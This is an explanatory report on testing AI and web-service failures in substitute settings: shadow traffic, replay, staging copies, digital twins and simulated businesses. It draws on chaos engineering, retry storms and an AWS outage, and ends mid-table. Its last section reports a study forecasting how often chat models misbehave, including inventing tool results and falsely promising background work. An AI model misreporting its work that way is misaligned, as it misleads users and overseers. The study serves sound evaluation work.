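# Testing for AI failure on shadow traffic, staging copies and digital twins instead of live services

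## Where an AI failure exercise can be run, and what each setting leaves out

An AI failure exercise is a planned rehearsal in which an organisation makes one of its AI components fail or degrade to see how the rest of the system and the people around it cope. The practice comes from software engineering, where some teams switch off servers on purpose to find out whether a website stays up. Its main tool is fault injection, which means deliberately introducing an error, delay, outage or wrong output at a chosen point in a system. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of faults in the messages that AI agents send each other, gives the usual reason for injecting faults, which is that many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live service.

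An organisation can run the exercise on its live service or on a substitute. A substitute is safer but may have lower fidelity, meaning that it reproduces the live behaviour under test less closely. Few published studies have injected the same AI fault in both settings, so much of the evidence on this trade-off is indirect.

### Outages and wrong answers

The easiest AI failure to rehearse is an outage, in which the model stops responding, requests return errors and an alarm goes off. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the infrastructure that serves language models, calls such failures loud. In a silent failure, the system returns the standard code for success and passes every health check, but the answer is wrong. Ordinary monitoring misses this because it tracks error rates, response times and availability, which measure whether a response arrived, not its quality. *Evaluation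 Blindness* (2026) classes 53% of the public AI incidents it could verify as silent. That figure may well be too low, since *FailureAtlas* reports that silent failures seldom get into incident records.

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented 22 silent incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. In one, an error page ended up in a cache, and the language model downstream turned it into a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system's 4,286 unit tests (automatic checks on small pieces of code) kept passing during most of the incidents. A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the problems, and the incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. Wu counted only silent failures, in one system with one human operator, so the study doesn't measure how common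 they are. But if human readers are the detector that works, an exercise in a setting without them leaves out the part most worth testing.

### A retailer that quotes wrong refunds

In a hypothetical example, a retailer's customer-service agent is a language model with access to order records and a refund tool. The retailer's policy is to give money back for 30 days and store credit after that. One morning the agent starts offering money back at six weeks.

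To rehearse this, the retailer replaces the normal AI with a degraded stand-in, which is either a deliberately worse model or an altered output. It then checks how many wrong quotes go out before anyone notices, whether the staff know how to switch the agent off, and whether they can find the customers it misled.

The most direct place to run a failure exercise is the live service, also called production, which real customers and staff depend on. Shadow traffic is a copy of live requests sent to a second system, which records its answers but shows them to nobody. In a replay, the retailer feeds stored conversations to the stand-in. A staging copy is a separate installation built to resemble the live service. A digital twin is a computer model of this particular retailer, kept up to date with data from the real business. In a simulated business, software simulates the customers, suppliers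 and tools of an artificial shop. The table gives the usual form of each setting, though real projects often mix them.

| Setting | Inputs and load | Data and connected services | Users | Staff | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live service | Real | Real | Real | Real | Customers, staff, the retailer |
| Shadow traffic | Real, copied as they arrive | Real to read, blocked or faked to write | Real, but they never see the answers | Usually absent | Nobody, unless the copy can change live records |
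| Replay | Real but old; load only if replayed at the original pace | Reconstructed or faked | Absent | Usually absent | Customers, if their stored conversations leak |
| Staging copy | Written by testers or generated | Test records, some services missing | Testers or software | Real, if they take part | Other teams that need the copy |
| Digital twin | Modelled from current data | Modelled from current data | Modelled | Modelled, sometimes real | Customers, if the twin's output steers live decisions |
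| Simulated business | Artificial | Artificial | Software | Usually software | Nobody directly |

### Real customers

In a live service, everything is real, including the harm. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, describes a chatbot that got a refund rule wrong by accident. It told a customer whose grandmother had just died that they could travel first and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. The customer spent $1,630.36 on two flights and applied for the discount. An airline representative admitted to "misleading words" on 8 February 2023, almost three months after the chat. Rivers ordered the airline to pay $812.02 and rejected its argument that it could not be liable for what the chatbot had told people. That argument would be even harder to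 make for a retailer that had degraded its agent on purpose.

That story contains most of what an exercise is meant to reveal. Somebody believed the chatbot's answer and spent money based on it, and the complaint then took weeks to reach a person who could get the chatbot corrected. Any substitute for the live service has to invent those steps or leave them out.

O'Reilly's *Chaos engineering*, a book by Netflix engineers, argues for experimenting on live systems because stored data, user input and other companies' systems behave differently outside the live service. Exposing only a small share of customers and keeping a stop button at hand can reduce the risk. Equal Experts' *Where to run a Chaos Day*, a guide from a software consultancy, also suggests using customers who have volunteered. That would spare customers who haven't agreed to take part, but volunteers who expect something odd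 probably read a refund quote more carefully than other people do.

### Real questions, and nobody to hear the answers

With shadow traffic, the normal agent answers each customer's message, and a copy of the message goes to the stand-in, whose reply is only logged. The live service is unaffected only while the two systems share nothing through which one could affect the other, although Microsoft's *Shadow Testing*, a page of engineering guidance, claims zero impact. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on trying new software on a small share of traffic, gives the example of a shared cache, which stores recent results so they don't have to be fetched again. The results for copied requests are already in the cache, so the system under test looks faster than it is.

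The danger is plainer with refunds, because a stand-in that can reach the real refund tool may pay customers who never saw its offer. Google similarly warns that artificial load on a billing system might start charging real credit cards. So the retailer has to cut the stand-in off from anything that writes to a live record. This makes the test less realistic; for example, the retailer won't learn whether the payments system would have refused a cash refund at six weeks.

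The conversation itself is harder to test. Suppose a customer writes that a pair of boots split after six weeks and asks for the money back. The live agent offers store credit, while the stand-in, whose replies the customer never sees, offers cash. The customer then asks how to spend the credit, and a copy of that question goes to the stand-in. Only the first message is a fair test of the stand-in, because every later message is a reply to the live agent.

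This is an open loop, meaning that nobody reacts to the tested system's outputs. In a closed loop, those reactions change the inputs the system receives next. Shadow traffic provides realistic inputs, and realistic load if the retailer copies all of its traffic, but it cannot show a customer accepting the wrong refund or calling angrily when the money doesn't arrive.

Research on self-driving cars has dealt with the same gap. In an open-loop driving test, the software proposes a path through a recorded scene and is scored on how closely it matches what the human driver did; its choices never alter the scene. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier studies found no correlation between such scores and real driving. *AMemGym* (2026), a test of memory in AI assistants, includes the same criticism of recorded conversations, which do not reflect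 the consequences of the agent's own actions.

It is less clear how much this matters for chat agents. *TurnFlow* (2026) compared frozen user messages with a simulated user who reacts, on the same 200 test cases. Models passed 35.0% of cases with the frozen messages and 36.5% with the reactive user, a difference of only three cases. The effects were much larger when one model was given the user messages from another model's conversation, with a "pass lift" of 45.8% in one direction and a "fail lift" of 54.2% in the other. It seems the average can stay about the same even when individual results depend on whose conversation was recorded. In the refund exercise, the recorded conversation always comes from the healthy agent, which could make the stand-in look better than it would if customers were responding to it.

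Replay has the same open loop but runs later, on recorded conversations. Its advantage is that the retailer can put the same thousand conversations through the healthy agent and the stand-in overnight, and again after each fix. But the order records no longer fit the questions, because a parcel that was in transit last month has since arrived. If the agent uses tools, something also has to supply the answers those tools would have given. In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), another language model did this.

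### Real staff in an imitation shop

An exercise on a staging copy can include the staff. The retailer has its support team work on the copy, degrades the agent and watches who raises the alarm. Equal Experts argues that a close enough replica teaches valuable lessons without the cost and risk of touching the live service, but it also describes how a replica can differ. The machines may be weaker, some connected services may be missing, and traffic may be too light to trigger an alert unless somebody lowers the threshold beforehand. Even a technically identical copy can mislead, because staff have often learned to ignore alerts from test systems and may not use the channels they would use in a real incident. An exercise that tests whether staff notice wrong refunds depends heavily on those habits.

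A staging copy also tends to hold fewer and simpler records than the live service. A staging shop might have a few hundred tidy orders, but no half-returned gift paid for partly by voucher, which is the kind of order a refund agent is likely to get wrong. The tools may be simulated as well. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) kept live tools out of large-scale tests because they limit the number of requests, they risk changing real customer data, and many have no isolated version for testing. Instead, it took the definitions of 281 tools from a production catalogue and used a language model to produce plausible responses, so the same tool could return different results in different scenarios. A customer-service agent in staging may therefore be tested on responses that a language model made up, not ones from real back-office systems.

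A digital twin is designed to keep its data current. The National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) defines it as a virtual model that mimics a real system, takes in data from that system as it changes, makes predictions and informs decisions. Information flows both ways between the twin and the system, which distinguishes a twin from an ordinary simulation. A staging copy loaded with last month's orders is not a digital twin. The retailer's twin might track today's orders, returns and call-centre queues, and predict how long the queues will be by Friday if one refund quote in ten is wrong.

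The customer behavior in that forecast is still an estimate, though, probably fitted to a period when the quotes were right. Such data would not show how people behave when an agent promises them cash and the warehouse refuses it. A risk specific to twins is that the simulated failure can affect the real shop. If the retailer normally lets the twin's predictions set staffing or stock, it has to break that link before the exercise.

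### Artificial people who answer back

In a simulated business, the agent's answers affect what happens next. The simulated customer gets the wrong quote, accepts it or argues, sends the boots back and complains when the money does not come. Because no real people are involved, the retailer can degrade the agent as much as it likes and let the consequences run for simulated months.

How informative simulated consequences are depends on how realistically the simulated people behave. Hagedorn and colleagues tested 14 driving systems in simulated traffic that followed simple rules and could not react to cars in neighbouring lanes, and in simulated traffic that had learned from real traffic. Nearly all the overall scores were lower in the learned traffic, but many systems did better at lane changes and other manoeuvres in which drivers must adjust to each other. The rule-based traffic had therefore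 made the systems look better overall but worse at these manoeuvres, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score could not have corrected the results.

In customer service, the closest real match to the refund example comes from the bank Nubank. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Nubank's card-support agent in Brazil on simulated customers with simulated tools. The tests compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions of the agent. The simulation ranked the same versions best and worst as the live data did, but swapped the middle two. The correlation between the scores was 0.74, on only four points. But the simulated customers wrote far more than real ones. In 89.0% of real conversations the customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total, against 22.4% of simulated ones, and simulated customers were more than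 twice as likely to stay for six turns or more. Such a simulation would rarely include the customer the retailer most needs to worry about, who types a dozen words, believes the wrong refund quote and leaves.

Alcobaça and colleagues used their simulation to choose between versions of an agent, not to inject faults, so their results are only indirect evidence about failure exercises. The simulation still caught failed tool calls and a model server set up without the component that reads tool calls. It did not test the bank's own back-end systems, their delays, lasting changes to records or side effects.

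In load testing, "open" and "closed" have another sense. In a closed model, a new request arrives only after an earlier one has finished, while in an open model requests arrive regardless. Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter (2006), in *Open Versus Closed*, found a vast difference in how systems behave under the two. Suppose the retailer simulates fifty customers who each wait for an answer before writing again. When the agent slows down, they send fewer messages and the queue never grows past fifty, whereas real customers would keep arriving on the first working day after Christmas. Shadow traffic reproduces these continued arrivals because they do not depend on the stand-in's speed.

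### When going live is worth it

Cameron, in *Chaos Engineering*, summarises the business case that Netflix engineers wrote for breaking their own live service. The main costs are the team (four engineers at Netflix) and the harm that experiments do, which should be orders of magnitude smaller than the harm from the outages they prevent. An organisation that could use a copy instead has to count only the benefit of finding problems that the copy would miss.

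Let q be the chance that a weakness exists, p the chance that an exercise in a given setting reveals it if it does, and L the loss that the organisation avoids by finding it. Going live is worth it when

q × (p_live − p_copy) × L > the extra expected harm and cost of going live.

As an invented example for the retailer, suppose q is 0.2, p_live is 0.8, p_copy is 0.5 and L is $5 million. The left side is then 0.2 × 0.3 × $5 million, or $300,000. If a live exercise has a 2% chance of getting out of control and doing $4 million of harm, and otherwise costs nothing extra, the right side is $80,000 and the retailer should run the exercise live. If a better copy raises p_copy to 0.75, the left side drops to $50,000 and the retailer should use the copy instead. The two sides are equal when p_copy is 0.72.

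The 2% is a reasonable way to think about an outage exercise, where most runs do little harm to anyone. An exercise that gives wrong answers is different because some harm is planned. If the stand-in misquotes 1,000 customers and making good each quote costs $60 (these figures are also invented), the right side grows by $60,000 with certainty. The retailer should also count its customers' losses there, including those that never appear in its accounts, such as a trip someone made because of a wrong quote.

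The rule also assumes that the live exercise would have revealed everything the copy reveals, which is often false. A simulated business can run ten thousand strange refund requests overnight, while a cautious live trial on 1% of customers may include none of them. Suppose the two settings find weaknesses independently, and the retailer runs the better copy first (p_copy = 0.75) and finds nothing. The chance that a weakness exists falls from 20% to about 6%. A live exercise would still catch 80% of whatever is left, which makes it worth about $235,000 against the original $80,000, so going live pays. If instead the live exercise finds everything the copy finds and only a little more, it is worth about $59,000 and the retailer should stay with the copy. The two cases have the same q, the same two values of p and the same L, but differ in how often the live service exposes a weakness that the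 copy has missed.

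## Web services: shadow traffic and the overloads it does not reproduce

Software engineers were deliberately causing failures in live web services years before companies offered language models to customers. Netflix published much of what it learned this way, including how to limit a failure to a few viewers at a time. Other engineers have since studied a kind of overload that shadow traffic cannot produce, because it depends on callers retrying requests that time out.

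### How Netflix came to break its live service

Netflix runs hundreds of small services on thousands of machines. One stores where a viewer stopped watching, and another picks the rows of titles on the home screen. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours. Netflix's engineers got so used to these shutdowns that they came to design every service to survive the loss of a server. Once a month they also simulate the failure of a whole region of Amazon's data centres by sending its traffic elsewhere.

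Slowdowns are harder to rehearse than outages. In *What I have learned doing chaos at Netflix*, Hochstein (2018) recalls that when he joined the company, it was using only Chaos Monkey, which shut servers down. Latency Monkey, which slowed services down, was "too dangerous". Netflix then built a tool that marks individual requests, so that engineers can fail or delay one kind of call for chosen users without affecting others.

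*Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a statement of the method that Netflix's engineers put online, gives the reason for testing on paying customers: "systems behave differently depending on environment and traffic patterns". Basiri, Behnam and colleagues add that Netflix is too big to copy in full. Even a full copy would differ from the live service, for example in how artificial clients behave or in the settings of DNS, the system that turns names such as netflix.com into machine addresses.

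The O'Reilly book illustrates this with an invented scenario based on real events. A viewer's phone comes back into coverage and sends several hundred queued requests to the same server at once. The server switches to stored answers, which take so little work that the automatic scaling software detects spare capacity and removes it. The viewer gets a less personalised page than usual and reloads it a few times. Other servers also switch to stored answers, more viewers reload, and eventually the reloads overwhelm the remaining servers.

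Each component here behaves sensibly, so tests of the components would all pass. The collapse happens because people react to answers that are slightly worse than they expect and come with no error message. A degraded AI model would give them the same kind of answers.

### Comparing small groups of viewers

Netflix's Chaos Automation Platform runs chaos experiments on a small share of live traffic. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the service that records where viewers stopped in a film. If that service fails, viewers should still be able to watch, though the film will start from the beginning.

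In the example, 180 servers call the bookmark service. The platform builds two extra clusters of two servers each, with the same software and settings as the 180. It picks 1% of users at random as a control group and another 1% as an experiment group, and routes each group to its own cluster. It then makes calls to the bookmark service fail for the experiment group only. The main measure is how many videos start successfully each second in each group. Since both clusters are new, equally small and running at the same time, a difference between them probably comes from the fault.

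An earlier version was more cautious. In the example in *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues, 2017), each group received 0.15% of the traffic for 30 minutes.

Giving each group its own servers simplifies the comparison and also means that a small experiment can exhaust a server's resources as a large failure would, while affecting only the people in the experiment. If the failing requests were spread over all 180 machines instead of concentrated on two, each machine would receive too few to run short of anything. One experiment of this type added about 900 milliseconds of delay to a call. The worker threads that handle such calls (ten per pool by default) were soon all waiting, so the software rejected new calls and served the fallback instead. The cause was a time limit far longer than the call normally needed, and the engineers shortened it.

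The platform also revealed other badly set time limits, and services that mattered more to the business than their owners had thought. But I would not credit all of these findings to real users.

A mirrored copy that received the same number of requests per server would probably have run out of threads too, because the fault does not depend on how viewers react.

Netflix limits the harm by running experiments only on weekdays between nine and five and capping their combined share of traffic at 5% in any region. Its usual monitoring data is about five minutes old, so the platform collects counts of video starts every second and stops an experiment when too many fail. According to the O'Reilly book, some experiments still spread to more users than planned and needed an emergency stop.

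Rare problems are also hard to detect in a small group. If one brand of television accounts for 0.1% of viewers (an invented figure) and fails completely, video starts fall by 0.1%, which is too small a drop to distinguish from ordinary variation. Netflix could include more of those televisions in the experiment, but its engineers were reluctant to expose the owners to more risk.

The choice of fault matters as much as the choice of users. Netflix's tool could produce only one type of error at each injection point. In one experiment, a service returned an error and the rest of the system coped well. But the injected error did not imitate another incident at Netflix, in which none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other services use to find them.

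### The case for a copy

Many practitioners think Netflix is a poor model for beginners. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, describes constant live experiments as a sign of maturity rather than a starting point. O'Reilly's *Chaos Engineering Distilled* reports that organisations new to the method more often run their exercises on a staging copy. Equal Experts defends the use of copies by citing a former member of the Netflix team, who said the team learned a lot by automating its experiments, before running any live.

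Netflix's own results lend this some support. Its engineers found contradictory settings without running an experiment, by gathering every service's time limits and retry settings on one screen. The O'Reilly book advocates live testing, but it also recommends a dry run in a test environment. If a team expects a fault to cause serious trouble, the book advises fixing the weakness before injecting the fault.

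The two camps mostly disagree about what to do once tests on the copy stop revealing problems. Equal Experts suggests mirroring traffic to get closer to live conditions without affecting users.

### How mirroring works

Mirroring produces shadow traffic. A proxy, a program that sits in front of the service, passes each request to the live service and sends a duplicate to the copy, where the engineers have injected a fault. Another program then compares the live service's answer with the copy's logged answer and reports the differences.

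Microsoft points to Diffy, a tool from Twitter that compares the responses of new and old versions of software. It is based on the premise that two versions are equivalent if they give similar responses to a large and varied enough set of requests. In a failure exercise, the engineers already know that the copy is worse, but want to find out how much worse and whether their alarms go off.

A language model may word the same refund rule differently each time, which makes it hard to judge whether two answers are similar. To account for this, the retailer can add a second, healthy copy, much as Netflix adds a control group. If the healthy copy disagrees with the live agent about the refund in 4% of conversations and the degraded copy disagrees in 14%, about ten percentage points of the disagreement are due to the fault.

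### What can go wrong with a mirror

Besides duplicating refunds, a copy that receives mirrored traffic might send a second confirmation email or reserve a second pair of boots. Blocking all of its writes prevents this but leaves the copy out of date. If a customer changes their address and then asks where the parcel is going, the copy will give the old address, which could be mistaken for a fault. The copy therefore needs a private database where its own changes take effect, but that database increasingly diverges from the live one during the test.

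Letting the copy read from the live database avoids the drift, but if the injected fault makes the copy's components repeat their queries, the extra queries go to the database that real customers are using. Sharing a limit on calls to an outside company's service carries a similar risk. This is easy to overlook with a rented AI model, where mirrored requests may count towards the same usage limit as live ones.

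Mirroring also puts names, addresses and complaints into a second system, often one that more engineers can open. The retailer can mask the personal details, but an agent cannot look up a masked order number. It is probably safer to give the copy the same access rules as the live service and delete its logs soon after the exercise.

Running the model twice also adds cost. If the retailer pays $40,000 a month for its model (again an invented figure), mirroring all of its traffic for a week adds about $9,300. A 5% sample adds less than $500 and may be plenty for comparing answers. But 5% of the traffic will not strain a full-sized copy, so a team that wants realistic load has to shrink the copy to match, as Netflix does with its two-server clusters.

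### Overloads that outlast their cause

Even a perfectly isolated mirror misses some overloads. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, described what they called metastable failures, in which a brief disturbance pushes a system into an overload that continues after the disturbance has gone. Such failures are rare and severe, and much easier to explain afterwards than to predict.

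*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes how a temporary overload can become a lasting one. A system is stable when its load is low enough for it to recover from any temporary overload. At higher load it is vulnerable, which means it works normally but a large enough trigger can start a feedback loop that keeps it overloaded. Both the trigger and the loop can add load or reduce capacity. The loop usually comes from retries, where a slow server causes callers to repeat their requests, which slows the server further.

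Companies deliberately run vulnerable systems because doing so saves money. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database can handle 300 requests a second, but adding a cache that answers 90% of requests lets the system serve 3,000. If the cache fails at that level of traffic, the database receives ten times the load it can handle.

Huang and colleagues studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, one from inside Twitter and the rest found by searching hundreds of public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of the incidents. The outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and at least four of Amazon's 15 major cloud outages in a decade were metastable failures. These figures are approximate because the researchers had to judge many cases from descriptions with little detail.

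### A retry storm, worked through

Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second and receives 80. Callers who get no answer within five seconds try again, up to twice. The server processes requests in order of arrival, has no limit on its queue, and cannot detect when a caller has given up. Its capacity then falls to 50 requests a second for one minute.

The queue grows by 30 requests a second. Requests that arrive more than about eight seconds into the fault wait longer than five seconds, so retries begin at around 13 seconds. From then on, the server finishes only requests that have already timed out. By 18 seconds, callers are sending their second retries, and the load has reached 80 × 3 = 240 requests a second.

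The service stays down after the fault ends. Capacity returns to 100, but the load is still 240, so the queue, already at nearly 8,900 requests, keeps growing. Every answer arrives too late to be useful.

A shadow copy with the same fault receives 80 requests a second throughout, because callers get prompt answers from the healthy live service and so don't retry. Its backlog reaches 30 × 60 = 1,800 requests. After the fault ends, it has spare capacity for 20 requests a second, so it clears the backlog in 90 seconds.

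| | Live service | Shadow copy |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per second before the fault | 80 | 80 |
| Requests per second 20 seconds into the fault | 240 | 80 |
| Backlog when capacity returns | About 8,900 | 1,800 |
| Change in backlog after that | Grows by 140 a second | Shrinks by 20 a second |
| Outcome | Stays down | Clears in 90 seconds |

Comparing waiting times in the copy's log with callers' time limits would reveal the danger without reproducing the collapse. The copy's slowest answers take 22.5 seconds, and about 9,300 requests wait longer than the five seconds that real callers allow. An engineer who checked only whether the copy recovered would miss this and conclude that the service is safe.

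Huang and colleagues also give a formula for the load below which a system always recovers. If the feedback loop can multiply the load by at most w and does not reduce capacity, the safe load is

normal capacity ÷ w.

With two retries, w is 3, and this server is safe only below about 33 requests a second. With one retry, it is safe below 50. For the server to be safe at 80, w has to stay under 1.25, which means fewer than one retry for every four original requests.

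Whether the service recovers also depends on how many requests the queue can hold. At 100 requests a second and a five-second limit, the dividing line is 500 requests. If the queue can hold only 400, an accepted request waits at most four seconds once capacity is back, so the answers arrive in time and the service recovers.

When a copied service slows down, mirroring misses only the retries from callers outside the copy, such as phones, customers and other companies' software. If engineers duplicate traffic where it enters the system and slow down a service several layers in, the copied services in between will still time out and retry. That is a good reason to duplicate requests as early as possible, as Equal Experts recommends. Replaying stored conversations also misses the outside callers' retries.

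A small live experiment can also miss the overload. Suppose all users share the overloaded server in the example, and 1% of them start sending three times as many requests. The load rises from 80 to 81.6, far below the capacity of 100. A live experiment reproduces the feedback loop only if enough users take part, or if it gives them a small server of their own to overload.

### Reproducing the collapse on purpose

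Twitter's engineers regularly raise the load on live services to look for problems. Huang and colleagues describe one such test, on a busy day, that pushed a core service into a metastable state. Longer queues filled the memory, so the software spent more time clearing it, which made the queues grow further. The load peaked 48 minutes into the test. Operators began to cut it at 83 minutes and cut it again at 106, but the share of successful requests stayed below target until they restarted the service. The service had run for years and been stress-tested regularly. Because staff were watching, the failure came nowhere near an outage.

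Huang and colleagues then reproduced the Twitter loop in a small Java program on one rented machine. They could do this because they already knew from the live test which loop to build.

They also built a small copy in which retries could cause a collapse. It consisted of a database on three modest servers and a client that sent about 6,200 requests a second, waited three seconds and retried up to four times. When they cut the main server's processing power by 80% for ten seconds, the system collapsed and did not recover. Attempts rose to around 20,000 a second, while successful requests fell by about 90%, to 600 a second. The system did recover when the cut lasted nine seconds, or when it was 78%. It also recovered from the original cut when the normal load was about 30% lower.

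A small copy can therefore show a retry storm if its clients retry, but it may not reliably show where the live service's tipping point lies. If one second or two percentage points separate recovery from collapse, small differences between the copy and the live service could easily reverse the result.

More recent work tries to identify the conditions for metastable failure before testing. Haeberlen (2025), in *Modeling Metastability*, sketches a simple model for predicting whether a system has metastable states. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) investigates which queue sizes, request rates and retry policies allow a retry storm, and *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) models a retry storm as a small program that schedules retries with no limit on resources.

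*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful comparison for choosing a test setting. Much of the work took place at Amazon's cloud business. The paper compares a mathematical model, a simulator and an emulator of the same system. The emulator runs on real cloud machines but sleeps instead of doing any work. The model takes seconds to analyse, the simulator minutes and the emulator hours. Stress tests on the real service take longest and need people to run them.

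Their example server can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Each request has a five-second time limit and up to five retries. They raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to 5. In the simulator, a server whose queue could hold 150 requests never recovered, while one with room for 35 did. Both results fit the rule of thumb above, which puts the dividing line at a queue of 50 requests (10 a second for five seconds).

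The emulator also collapsed with the longer queue, but retries made up a 20% higher share of requests than in the simulator, and the researchers were still looking for the reason. They use the fast tools to search thousands of configurations and save the slow ones for the few that look dangerous. They also report that service operators get little practical value from the faster tools' results until a test on the real system confirms them.

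### Amazon's outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, had an outage of DynamoDB, a central database service, in its Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* is detailed enough for readers to distinguish the parts of the failure that a small copy of the system could have shown from those that required a large-scale system.

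The trigger was a fault in DNS automation. One program writes plans that list the machines behind each address, and three independent copies of another program apply them. One copy became unusually slow. While it was working through an old plan, another copy applied a much newer one and began deleting outdated plans. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with its old one, because it had checked the plan's age only once, at the start. The clean-up deleted that old plan, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

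Testers could reproduce this sequence with just two of the programs and a handful of addresses, by pausing one program after its check and letting the other run ahead. The test is hard mainly because someone has to think of it first, and it is better run on a copy, since the same pause in the live service could cause the outage.

AWS restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., but EC2, its service for renting virtual servers, did not recover at the same time. An EC2 management program holds a lease on each physical server and has to check in with the server every few minutes, which requires DynamoDB. Leases had started to expire during the outage. The program now tried to renew them across the whole region, but there were so many that the work timed out before it was finished and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it.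 At 4:14 they limited incoming work and began restarting the machines that ran the program, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 the program held leases on all the servers again.

The collapse fits the description of a metastable failure, although AWS does not use that term, because it continued for three hours after DynamoDB recovered and ended when engineers cut the load and cleared the queues. In this case the retries came from Amazon's own software, so a copy could have contained the whole loop without any outside users.

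A smaller copy would have had to preserve the right proportions to show the collapse. Suppose, using invented figures, that the region has 100,000 servers, the program renews 200 leases a second, and renewals time out after 300 seconds. Renewing every lease takes 500 seconds, which exceeds the timeout. A copy with 1,000 servers and an equally fast program finishes in five seconds and looks healthy. To keep the proportions the same and see the collapse, the engineers would have to slow the program to two renewals a second.

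AWS's response suggests that it had not rehearsed this recovery at scale. The company already ran scale tests, and it announced more that will test lease recovery.

The later stages would have been harder to copy because they involved several systems at once, and a copy of the lease program alone would not have reproduced them. After the leases returned, a backlog of network updates left new servers without working connections. Health checks on Amazon's load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, then failed for working equipment, and automatic rules took it out of service. EC2 did not return to normal until 1:50 p.m. Some callers to businesses that used Amazon's call-centre product heard busy tones or silence.

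A smaller failure during the outage resembles the problem of wrong AI answers. AWS had designed its customer-support site to bypass an account-data system if that system failed to respond successfully. The system did respond, but with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers. A fallback triggered only by errors does not protect against wrong answers. Engineers could have found this flaw on a very small copy by simulating an invalid response instead of a missing one.

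### Model servers and AI agents

There is little direct evidence of retry storms in AI services. Isaacs and colleagues list an OpenAI outage among recent, widely reported metastable failures but do not analyse it.

Their method should still carry over to many AI services, because it represents a service only by its queue, its worker threads, its callers' time limits and retries, and the time each request takes, whatever the server computes. A server that runs a language model and queues its requests has the same parts. Whether it is vulnerable depends on its actual load and settings, which have yet to be measured for model servers.

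AI agents could make the multiplication worse. If an agent repeats a failed step up to twice, and the software library beneath it also retries each call up to twice, one step can send nine requests. By the formula above, a model server that can handle 100 requests a second would then be safe only below about 11. This estimate is based on assumed retry settings, not measurements of a real agent. Testers could check it by injecting faults into agents on a staging copy, as long as many agents share one model server and that server is as close to its limit as the live one.

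## OpenAI's replay of past conversations to forecast a model's failures

Before releasing a new AI model, a developer can test it on questions that staff wrote or picked because they are hard. Such tests show how the model behaves in difficult cases, but not how often it will misbehave with ordinary users. In June 2026 OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method that estimates that rate through replay, in which the new model answers stored messages that people sent to an older one. OpenAI also measured the same misbehaviour in the live service after release, so the accuracy of the estimates can be checked.

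### How the replay works

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a program picks a user's message at random from recent conversations and deletes everything after it. The new model then writes the next reply. For example, if somebody asked ChatGPT three questions about a tax form and the program picked the third, the new model would see the first two questions, the old model's answers to them and the third question, and would answer only the third.

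An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. The researchers then finalise grading instructions for each kind, and a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, follows them to mark the replies that show it. The share of replies marked is the forecast rate for that kind of misbehaviour. After release, GPT-5 Thinking marks a sample of live replies using the same instructions, and the researchers compare the two rates.

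The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason in writing before they answer. More than half of the conversations came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 in March. The graders tracked 20 categories of failure for GPT-5.4. Eleven covered content that OpenAI does not allow, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine covered dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or promising to keep working in the background.

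OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It also left out business customers and any conversation with an attached file. If a retailer excluded attachments too, its test would omit every conversation in which a customer sent a photograph of split boots.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The researchers compared the replay with two simpler ways of forecasting. One used Challenging Prompts, a test set of real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that a new model would misbehave as often as the model before it.

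The replay was good at predicting whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Over three releases, 13 of the rates for disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay got the direction right for 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts for 7 (54%). But three of the six misses for the hard prompts concerned extremism, where that test set showed 0% unsafe answers before and after each release and so predicted no direction. Without extremism, the replay was right for 9 out of 10 and the hard prompts for 7 out of 10.

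The actual rates were harder to forecast. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the method, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast was 15 or about 7. Across three releases, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the live rates on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. Calculated from the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for a forecast that simply repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

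The formal test for GPT-5.4 also found no overall gain over repeating the old rates. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts, in replies per 100,000.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast by replay | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
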